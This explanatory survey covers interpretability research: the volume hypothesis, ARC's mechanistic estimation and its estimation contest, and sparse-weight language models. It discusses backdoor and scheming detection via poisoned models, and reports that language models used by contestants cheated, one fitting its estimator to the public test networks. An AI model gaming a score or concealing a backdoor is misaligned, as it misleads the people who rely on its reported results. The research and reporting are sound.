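Networks from the largest regions may also be more robust to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared them with ordinarily trained networks on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised some noisy data, the networks from the largest regions kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the ordinarily trained ones fell to about 75 per cent. This matters for evaluating a model's safety, because two networks can do equally well on a test and respond very differently to further training.

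### How to measure a volume without guessing

Pakman and colleagues suspected that Yang's group and Peleg and Hein had disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so volume could be measured by counting weight settings. Their three networks had 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 weights. The smallest has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Their largest training set had 600 images in ten categories, and a network that guessed each label at random would need about 10⁶⁰⁰ tries to fit it.

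They therefore used the **Wang-Landau method**, which physicists invented in 2001 to count the states of a system when some kinds are vastly rarer than others. The aim is to estimate *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of weight settings that get *A* training images and *Q* test images right. A program wanders through the possible networks as follows:

1. Set the estimate of *g* to 1 for every pair of scores, and set a correction factor *f* to *e*, about 2.718.
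2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and work out the new scores *A*′ and *Q*′.
3. Accept the change with probability *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′), or always if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise go back to the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of *g* for the current scores by *f*, and add 1 to a count of visits to those scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the program has visited every pair of scores about equally often. Then clear the counts, replace *f* with its square root, and continue with finer corrections.
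6. Stop when *f* is almost exactly 1.

Suppose there are only two possible pairs of scores, and a thousand times as many networks have the first pair as the second. A program that accepted every move would spend a thousand times as long on networks with the first pair. With the correct values of *g*, it accepts every move from the first group to the second but only one in a thousand of the moves back, so it spends equal time on each. Equal numbers of visits are therefore a sign that the estimates of *g* are right.

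To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks that made at most five mistakes on the training images and whose test scores fell within a limited range. They divided that range into overlapping parts, ran a separate search on each, and let neighbouring searches swap networks. The runs with 300 or 600 examples still took 11 to 27 days each on workstations with four or six graphics processors.

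Almost all the networks that fitted the training data perfectly had about the same test score, so guess-and-check would almost always give that score. The table compares it with the average score for gradient descent that used all the training images at each step. It covers two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing.

| Network and images | 30 examples: guessed / trained | 300 examples: guessed / trained | 600 examples: guessed / trained |
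|---|---|---|---|
| Base, digits | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| Deeper, digits | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Wider, digits | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Base, clothing | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Deeper, clothing | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Wider, clothing | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

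Gradient descent did better in every comparison, but its lead shrank as the amount of data grew. For the base network on digits, the lead fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles the earlier results. In their view, gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

The trend is less regular than this suggests. They also ran gradient descent in small batches, and with those runs included, the lead grew between 300 and 600 examples in four of 12 comparisons. A lead in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach a perfect score. Measured by the ratio of mistakes, the advantage of gradient descent grew on digits and shrank on clothing. On digits, the guessed base network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the one trained by gradient descent with 30 examples, and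 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The other two architectures followed the same pattern.

The earlier experiments may have disagreed for reasons besides the amount of data. The tasks, the networks and the quality of the ordinary training differed too, and Chiang and colleagues' experience shows how much the quality of the training can matter.

The experiments support a modest version of the volume hypothesis. Random networks that fit the data do far better than chance, so the architecture contributes a lot. Whether gradient descent adds much more seems to depend on the task, and there is no simple rule yet for predicting when it will.

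### The odds of drawing one particular network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how likely random weights are to produce a network that behaves almost identically to a given trained one. This probability is the trained network's **local volume**. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate it to be one in 10^(360,000,000).

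Their method moves away from the trained weights in a random direction until the model's outputs have changed by more than a set amount, and records the distance *r*. It repeats this in many directions and estimates the volume from the average of *r*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of weights. This average is very hard to estimate because *n* is large. With only 1,000 weights, a direction in which the network can move twice as far as usual counts 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times as much as an ordinary one. A random sample will probably miss such a direction, so the estimates are almost always too low. Scherlis and Belrose improved them by favouring directions in which the outputs change slowly, using information that a common training algorithm already records. They say they do not know how close the improved estimates are to the truth.

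The result most relevant to safety comes from an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse and had a smaller local volume. The difference in volume appeared even when they measured it using only ordinary training images, on which the two copies behaved alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and scheming, where a model conceals its real aims.

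That hope goes well beyond what the experiment showed. The researchers had a normal copy for comparison, which an auditor of a commercial model would probably lack. The poisoned copy had the larger volume for much of its training, until about step 30,000. A small volume indicates complicated behaviour, not bad intentions. A model's volume also shrinks as it learns useful facts, as the Pythia model's did throughout training. If scheming added little complexity, the method might miss it.

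Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples networks exactly in proportion to their volume and how well they fit the data, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker form, in which volume governs which of several separate regions of good solutions training reaches, but not which point it reaches inside that region. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a forum post from an alignment training programme mentored by the researcher Evan Hubinger, is more critical of explanations based on size. It argues that "generalization is not just a question of broad basins" (regions of low loss).

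Singular learning theory, a related line of research, instead studies how fast the region of low-loss weights shrinks as the limit on the loss tightens. If the volume of weights within *c* of the lowest loss is roughly proportional to *c*^λ for small *c*, then λ measures the network's complexity, with a lower value meaning a simpler network. Researchers have estimated λ for parts of language models, so it is more practical than guess-and-check for studying them.

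### Guessing in large models

There is little evidence that these results transfer to frontier systems. Simplicity bias has appeared in several architectures and seems likely to be general. The relative contributions of architecture and gradient descent are much less certain, because they changed with the data and the task even among small image classifiers. Language models also do not fit their training text perfectly, since the next word is not always predictable, so they have no perfect solutions of the kind compared in these experiments.

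Random guessing does work in large models that have already been trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to all the weights of existing language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They tried thousands of these changes, kept the 50 or so models that did best on a task such as arithmetic or programming, and chose each answer by a vote among them. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, including a form of reinforcement learning that AI companies use to improve reasoning. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

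In models with up to 32 billion weights, the share of random changes that improved a model rose with its size. The effect also appeared in a toy model that continued simple curves, but only when the model had first learned several kinds of curve. Without any prior training, good solutions were too far from the starting weights for guessing to find them. After training on only one kind of curve, the nearby networks were too similar for guessing to help.

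This does not support the volume hypothesis, because gradient descent had already done the hard part by finding the region in which to guess. But it weakens the assumption that guessing is too wasteful to be commercially useful. The guesses are independent, so a company with enough chips could make them all at once and finish sooner than with methods that need hundreds of sequential steps. Gan and Isola present the method as a way to study large models rather than as a replacement for existing training. Voting requires up to 50 times as much computation per answer, though they show that a single model can learn to imitate the group.

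As far as the public record shows, this method did not come from the research on small networks, but that research gives others reason to try something similar. Yang and colleagues suggest designing new training methods to find large regions. Peleg and Hein found that narrow networks have good solutions which gradient descent misses, and ask whether a better method could make today's very large networks unnecessary. An answer would be worth a great deal to AI companies. Guess-and-check cannot supply one, since it only shows that the better solutions exist. The Wang-Landau method took weeks, and the randomly drawn networks still misread more than a fifth of handwritten digits.

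## Accounting for a tiny network's accuracy from its weights

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to say how often it is right without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of *K* numbers, using 151 seeds and four values of *K*, and gave computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

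The simplest proof is by brute force, running the network on every possible input and counting the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it soon takes a lot of compute. Four numbers that can each take 64 values make 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and every additional number multiplies that total by 64.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the attention part favours larger numbers, and the network then outputs whichever number received the most attention. Measuring how much attention each number gets, and how strongly the network copies it, takes only several thousand calculations. For each possible largest number, the proof needs to check only the combination of other numbers that would interfere most. If the network is right even in that case, it must be right on every input with the same largest number.

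Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the errors shift the score in the wrong direction. If a hundred such errors each shift a score by 1, the proof must allow for a shift of 100, although errors with random signs would usually add up to about 10.

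An estimate can treat those errors as random, but it then loses the guarantee. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, took this approach to the same task at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimating the average probability that a network gives to the right answer. A **mechanistic estimate** is a figure deduced from a network's weights rather than inferred from a sample of its answers.

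### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 weights and argues that explaining why a trained network does well amounts to giving a mechanistic estimate of how well it does. Such an estimate can be very poor. If a network has to choose between ten answers, someone who has not looked inside it might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent. That is a mechanistic estimate, but it explains almost nothing about a network that is right 95 per cent of the time.

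The stricter of ARC's two standards is **surprise accounting**, which counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and an outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. The total is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term covers the facts about the weights that the researcher had to check, and the second covers anything about the accuracy that those facts do not predict.

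ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Roughly, if one in 2ⁿ random networks would do as well, training has supplied *n* bits. A higher total means that something counted as a coincidence in the explanation should have followed from something else.

### Ten weights

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With only two numbers, that is the position of the smaller one. The smallest of these networks has ten weights and two neurons, and it reads the numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁ one after the other. After the first number its neurons hold

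*a* = max(0, *x*₀) and *b* = max(0, −*x*₀)

ARC's analysis led it to a version with hand-picked weights that never makes a mistake. When that version reads the second number, the neurons become

*a*′ = max(0, *x*₁ − *a* + *b*) = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₀)

*b*′ = max(0, *a* − *b* − *x*₁) = max(0, *x*₀ − *x*₁)

The score for the first position is *a*′ − *b*′ and the score for the second is *b*′ − *a*′. With the numbers 0.3 and 0.8, *a*′ is 0.5 and *b*′ is 0, so the network correctly picks the first position.

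The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but they do not balance perfectly. To find out how often this causes a mistake, picture every pair of inputs as a point on a plane. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the network's output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and this divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is

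*c*₀*x*₀ − *c*₁*x*₁

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right if this is positive whenever *x*₀ is the larger number and negative whenever *x*₁ is.

In four of the wedges the sign is always correct. The line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the right answer changes, runs through the other two. There the network would be perfect only if *c*₀ and *c*₁ were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. ARC draws the inputs from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate is the size of the two gaps as a share of a full turn:

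(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This figure is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. Calculating it takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The surprise comes from the facts that ARC had to check along the way:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights that link one step to the next is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
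| Which of *c*₀ and *c*₁ is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That *c*₀ and *c*₁ agree to one part in 2,048 in each of the other two | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after that. Forty bits corresponds to a coincidence of about one in a trillion. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied that much optimisation, since the network could hardly have become so accurate without balancing those coefficients. ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network, though this is partly a judgement because it did not measure the optimisation directly.

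### Thirty-two weights, then 432

The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so checking every region stops working for deeper networks. An explanation that covered every region would soon contain more bits than the weights and take longer than sampling.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used symmetries to keep the analysis manageable. In the hand-built network above, changing the sign of both inputs swaps the two neurons and reverses the answer, so analysing half of the plane is enough. The 32-weight network's symmetries are only approximate. ARC made two estimates, which relied on different symmetries and needed different amounts of computation. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one.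 It again built a better version by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

ARC has not yet been able to account for the accuracy of a third network, which has 432 weights. It reads ten numbers with 16 neurons and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Over ten steps, the neurons could be on or off in up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of these can never occur, but far too many remain to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

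It found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads a new number *x*, they change approximately as follows:

neuron 2 ← max(0, neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← max(0, *x* − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose the numbers are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. After the first number, neurons 2 and 4 hold 0 and 0.5. After the second they hold 0.5 and 0.7, and after the third they hold 1.2 and 0. Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step (or zero if none was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it.

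Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 compares the newest number with the largest so far. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave out the second and third most recent numbers, respectively. Leaving a number out is useful because the maximum changes only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built a network with 22 neurons that calculates all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and gets 99 per cent of its answers right.

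This description is only approximate for the first five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that do not fit it. ARC has no way to work out how the small errors combine. It can explain a good deal about how the network works, but it cannot deduce that the accuracy is 95.3 per cent rather than, say, 90.

ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same computation. Volunteers have since described more of the neurons, partly by fitting formulas to observed activations. This does not meet the challenge, because the estimate has to come from the weights. No solution seems to have been published yet, and ARC said at the outset that it would consider one a major breakthrough.

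### Competing with random sampling

The challenge uses ARC's second and easier standard. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, estimating it from *N* random inputs gives an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. For the 432-weight network and 10,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over networks trained with different seeds or, to save computation, over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

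ARC conjectures that a good enough explanation always makes this possible. It calls the conjecture the **matching sampling principle**, and sets it out in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Let *T* be the time it takes to run a network once and *V* the variance of its outputs. For any network and any tolerance ε, there should be an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that allows a mechanistic estimator to satisfy

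running time ≤ constant × *T*/ε²

average squared error ≤ ε² · *V*

Averaging 1/ε² random samples would achieve the same accuracy. To rule out explanations that merely contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen versions of the question.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC illustrates it with an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the analysis of the network's structure suggests that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. The estimate may be raised only if there is an explanation of why they should.

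Sampling works well for measuring a tiny network's accuracy, but it is nearly useless for very rare events. ARC is interested in the probability that a powerful AI system will do something catastrophic. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs, on average, to observe one case by sampling. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

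ARC does not expect people to understand most explanations of this kind. They might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would use them to produce the estimate. Most of the ambitious camp in interpretability, by contrast, wants explanations that people can follow.

### Wide random networks

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that it could beat sampling at estimating the average output of a class of much larger networks over Gaussian inputs. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the work. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network without attention, like the one that computes XOR. ARC chose the weights at random and did not train the networks.

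The method, **cumulant propagation**, follows a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance and the third measures how lopsided it is. In a Gaussian distribution, all the cumulants after the second are zero. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The inputs are Gaussian, so the weighted sum that enters each neuron in the first layer is Gaussian too, and its variance is the sum of the squares of the neuron's weights.
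2. The neuron turns negative sums into zero. If the sum has standard deviation σ, the average activation is exactly σ/√(2π). With ARC's usual random weights, σ is about 1.41 and the average is about 0.56.
3. These activations are no longer Gaussian, since none is negative. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of them, and a sum of many roughly independent quantities is close to Gaussian. The algorithm treats it as Gaussian and adds corrections for the largest departures.
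4. It repeats this for every layer until it reaches the output.

The approximation in step 3 improves as the network gets wider. If the activations were independent, the third cumulant of the sum would be

Σ *w*ᵢ³ · κ₃(*h*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight on activation *h*ᵢ and κ₃(*h*ᵢ) is that activation's third cumulant. In a network of width *n*, the weights are around √(2/*n*) in size, so their cubes are of order *n*^(−3/2). Even if all *n* terms had the same sign, they would add up to something of order 1/√*n*, while the variance stays about the same at any width.

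For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε, while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε². This has been proved for cases where the required precision rises fast enough with the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. They often took longer to run, however, because ARC had not tried to optimize them for its hardware.

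The algorithm did even better on rare events. For example, using as much computation as a million sampling runs, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 per cent. A million samples would probably not include the event.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper, since every layer adds approximation errors that later layers carry forward. It also depends on the weights being random. Training can create particular departures from the Gaussian that are large and important, which the algorithm would not track. Other successes have also come from random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes related estimators for problems with no learned weights, such as counting the solutions to a random logic puzzle.

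### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was confident that someone could improve on its algorithms, and launched a contest with the platform AIcrowd to find out how. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that contestants receive the weights of random networks and estimate the average activations in the last layer. They can use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. AIcrowd multiplies each entry's squared error by the share of the compute budget it used, down to a minimum share, so an entry can improve its score by being more accurate or using less compute.

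AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced that the first main phase would use deep networks, with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. The table shows some scores from the public leaderboard, where lower is better. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with the help of a language model, compares them with the score for ordinary random sampling.

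| Entry | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Improvement on sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 6.47 | none |
| Cumulant-style estimator by Team Puffi | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |
| Fixed set of input points, by skye_nygaard | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| Fixed points plus a cumulant-based correction, by Team Puffi | 0.91 | 7.1 times better |
| Highest-ranked entry, method unpublished | 0.18 | 35 times better |

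The most common successful method replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly in all directions. One contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used the same 66,048 points for every network. This made the squared error 2.7 times smaller than random sampling's, and the rest of the gain came from faster matrix multiplication. Like random sampling, the estimator ran the network and averaged the results. It involved no search for structure in the weights, so it made no progress towards ARC's larger goal.

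Cumulant methods performed poorly on 32-layer networks. According to jamesrahenry, Team Puffi's estimator had 77 per cent less error than ARC's approach in the team's tests, but still about eight times as much as the fixed points. The same team did improve its fixed-point entry with a cumulant-based estimate of the average activations at layer 9. It measured how far the fixed points' averages differed from this estimate, predicted the effect on the last layer, and subtracted a correction from the final averages, which reduced the error by 17.6 per cent. This suggests that mechanistic methods can be useful alongside sampling before they can replace it.

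jamesrahenry also tested how the comparison depends on the shape of the network. At a width of 64, a simple analytic method fell behind sampling before 24 layers, but at a width of 1,024 it kept up until at least 48. The contest's combination of 256 neurons and 32 layers was almost exactly where the two methods drew level. The organisers reached a similar view and made the networks in the second phase wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, so that cumulant methods would be more competitive, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains. One early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave three-quarters of the weight to an analytic estimate and one-quarter to sampling, and scored about 25 per cent better than its baseline.

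Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due on 15 November. As of early December, there seems to be no public announcement of the final ranking. The ranking will depend on networks that contestants have not seen, so the Phase 1 scores are provisional evidence. They are also hard to learn from. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier part of the survey, cites a contestant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public description.

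### How much of the work AI did

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to see whether AI could make progress on ARC's research problems by improving a score. Many contestants had the models do most of the work. skye_nygaard set the direction and chose which versions to keep, but language models wrote most of the code and helped with the ideas, the experiments and the report. Another contestant in jamesrahenry's survey had used billions of tokens without editing a line of code by hand, and wondered whether so many teams had arrived at similar methods because they were asking similar models.

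Some of the language models that contestants used cheated. GPT-5.5, for example, fitted an estimator to the public test networks, and the contestant discovered this only after asking a second model to check its work. Two entries with extremely good scores disappeared from the public leaderboard in the final rescoring of Phase 1, and no published technique could account for their scores. Another contestant disclosed that his best score exploited a bug in the software that counts FLOPs, which counted only about half of some calculations. Optimising for a precise target tends to exploit its flaws, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) cannot learn much from a score until someone has understood the method behind it. ARC had anticipated part of this problem. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve separate prizes for methods that improve understanding, and state that ARC is less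 interested in heavy sampling or opaque code that a language model has optimised.

The loose definition of "mechanistic" makes it hard to give AI systems a better target. ARC had hoped to replace it with a stronger, fully formal conjecture about the sum of an estimator's squared errors over every possible compute budget, measured in whole runs of the network. For sampling, the errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the sum finite. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with that property.

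On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a version of this conjecture, which makes the main conjecture very likely false. The counterexample arrived when ARC was about to publish six months of work on the subject. ARC researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on it. Hilton and colleagues now call this effort a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. The counterexample does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle. ARC is putting more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure while it waits for AI systems that are even better at the technical work.

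### From random networks to trained ones

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a trained network of useful size. ARC mentions progress on trained networks with two layers, but the largest trained network in AlgZoo on which it has roughly matched sampling has 32 weights. The results on random networks involve much larger networks, with over 16 million weights each in Phase 2, but they rely on Gaussian inputs and random weights, which language models don't have. The contest's best documented methods may be even less transferable. For instance, skye_nygaard's estimator returns zeros for any network that is not exactly 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep.

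ARC's plan for closing the gap resembles a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step is to update the estimate after each step of training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes this would work. Researchers would watch for structure as it appears during training, turn it into advice for the estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability. If building the explanation took as much compute as training the model, the alignment tax would be 100 per cent, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

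Turning structure into advice is the difficult step, as AlgZoo illustrates. Researchers could run the finished 432-weight network as often as they liked and identified what five of its neurons do, but they still could not estimate its accuracy from its weights. An automatic method might do better than people, but it would have to work on networks billions of times larger.

If the plan succeeded, spillover would be a more serious question than it is for the circuits of an XOR network. In **mechanistic training**, gradient descent lowers an estimate of the loss computed from the weights, instead of the loss on a batch of examples. ARC has demonstrated this by training one random network to imitate another of a different width, and the result was no better than ordinary training. ARC argues that mechanistic training would be valuable even if it were only as efficient as ordinary training, because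 it could account for a dangerous event that never appeared in the training examples. The resulting models would make different mistakes and generalise differently.

A training method like that would interest any AI company, because reducing rare failures from the weights alone would make its product more reliable as well as safer. Such a method is still remote, and for now a developer has little reason to use an algorithm that performs worse than ordinary training and does not yet work on trained networks. But the lack of commercial spillover is due to the early state of the research. Enumerating circuits will always take too much compute for large models, whereas ARC is trying to make mechanistic estimates efficient enough to use on frontier systems.

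## Language models with almost all weights set to zero

ARC and its volunteers could describe only some of the neurons in a network with 432 weights, partly because most of the others had so many connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models to have very few connections in the first place. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a team member wrote that this comes "at a terrible cost" because the models are so expensive to train. The team accepted the cost because having few connections makes the circuits so clean. The project is the clearest case of a leading AI company knowingly building a model it could never sell.

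### Superposition

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is **superposition**, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own.

The same can happen in the running total that passes from layer to layer in a transformer. This total is a list of numbers, called channels. A model with only two channels can keep track of three concepts. The two numbers define a point on a plane, and each concept has an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that concept's arrow. The result is 1 if only that concept is present, and −0.5 if only one of the others is. A neuron that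 turns negative numbers into zero can remove this interference, so the arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, although neither channel can be interpreted by itself.

Superposition also makes the connections hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe **interference weights**, which connect two concepts only because those concepts share channels. These weights are useless or even harmful. They may strongly connect two concepts that never occur together, so someone reading the weights would see a mechanism where there is none.

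If superposition is the problem, an ordinary network may be a compressed version of a much larger one with few connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) created this compression deliberately. They first trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Most of the neurons they examined had one clear meaning. They then trained a smaller, ordinary set of neurons to imitate the original ones, and each new neuron mixed about 150 of them.

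### Training a sparse model

Gao and colleagues tried to train the larger, uncompressed kind of network directly. Most of their models had 8 layers and 2,048 channels, with a design close to GPT-2's. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python code written by other OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. Each training step worked as follows:

1. Update every weight as usual, including those that are currently zero.
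2. In each table of weights, keep the ones furthest from zero and set the rest to zero.

The model starts training with all its weights in use. The researchers then steadily reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

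Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both, because the same number of connections could then be arranged in more ways. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Finding the smallest circuit

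The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens, to measure how interpretable the models were. In one task, the model has to predict whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds items to them differently.

For each task, a **pruning** program looks for the smallest circuit that can still do it. The program gives every node an on-off switch. A node here is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the running total. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation. The program then uses gradient descent to minimise

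task loss + *k* × number of nodes left on

where *k* sets the price of keeping a node. A switch cannot be half on, so the program uses a smooth approximation to work out which way to move it. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. The results depend heavily on the settings, so the researchers made 256 pruning runs for every combination of model and task. For 20 tasks, that is 5,120 runs per model.

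The circuits in a sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablations showed that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

### Closing a string

The researchers interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. The simplest closes a string with the right quotation mark, and it uses an attention head, one of the units that move information between positions. A head compares a number at the current position, the query, with a number at each earlier position, the key. Where the match is strong, it copies a third number, the value, to the current position. The circuit works like this:

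1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type.
3. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

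The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main parts (the two neurons, the key and query channel, and the value channel) have only 41 connections to the whole network. The researchers therefore think someone could have found this circuit just by following the connections, without knowing which task to look for.

They also tested whether the query is constant. Fixing it at one value over all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, less than a fifth of the rise from removing it, so treating the query as constant is only slightly wrong.

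### Counting brackets

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. Two are right when the list is inside another list.

1. The token for an opening bracket writes to three channels, which mark its position.
2. An attention head pays equal attention to every token so far, so what it copies is the average of these marks. A higher average means deeper nesting.
3. A second head responds only if the average is above a threshold, and the model then writes two brackets.

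The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. In a text of 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1, so the model gets both cases right. But in a text of 80 tokens, two brackets give only 0.025, so the model will probably write one bracket instead of two.

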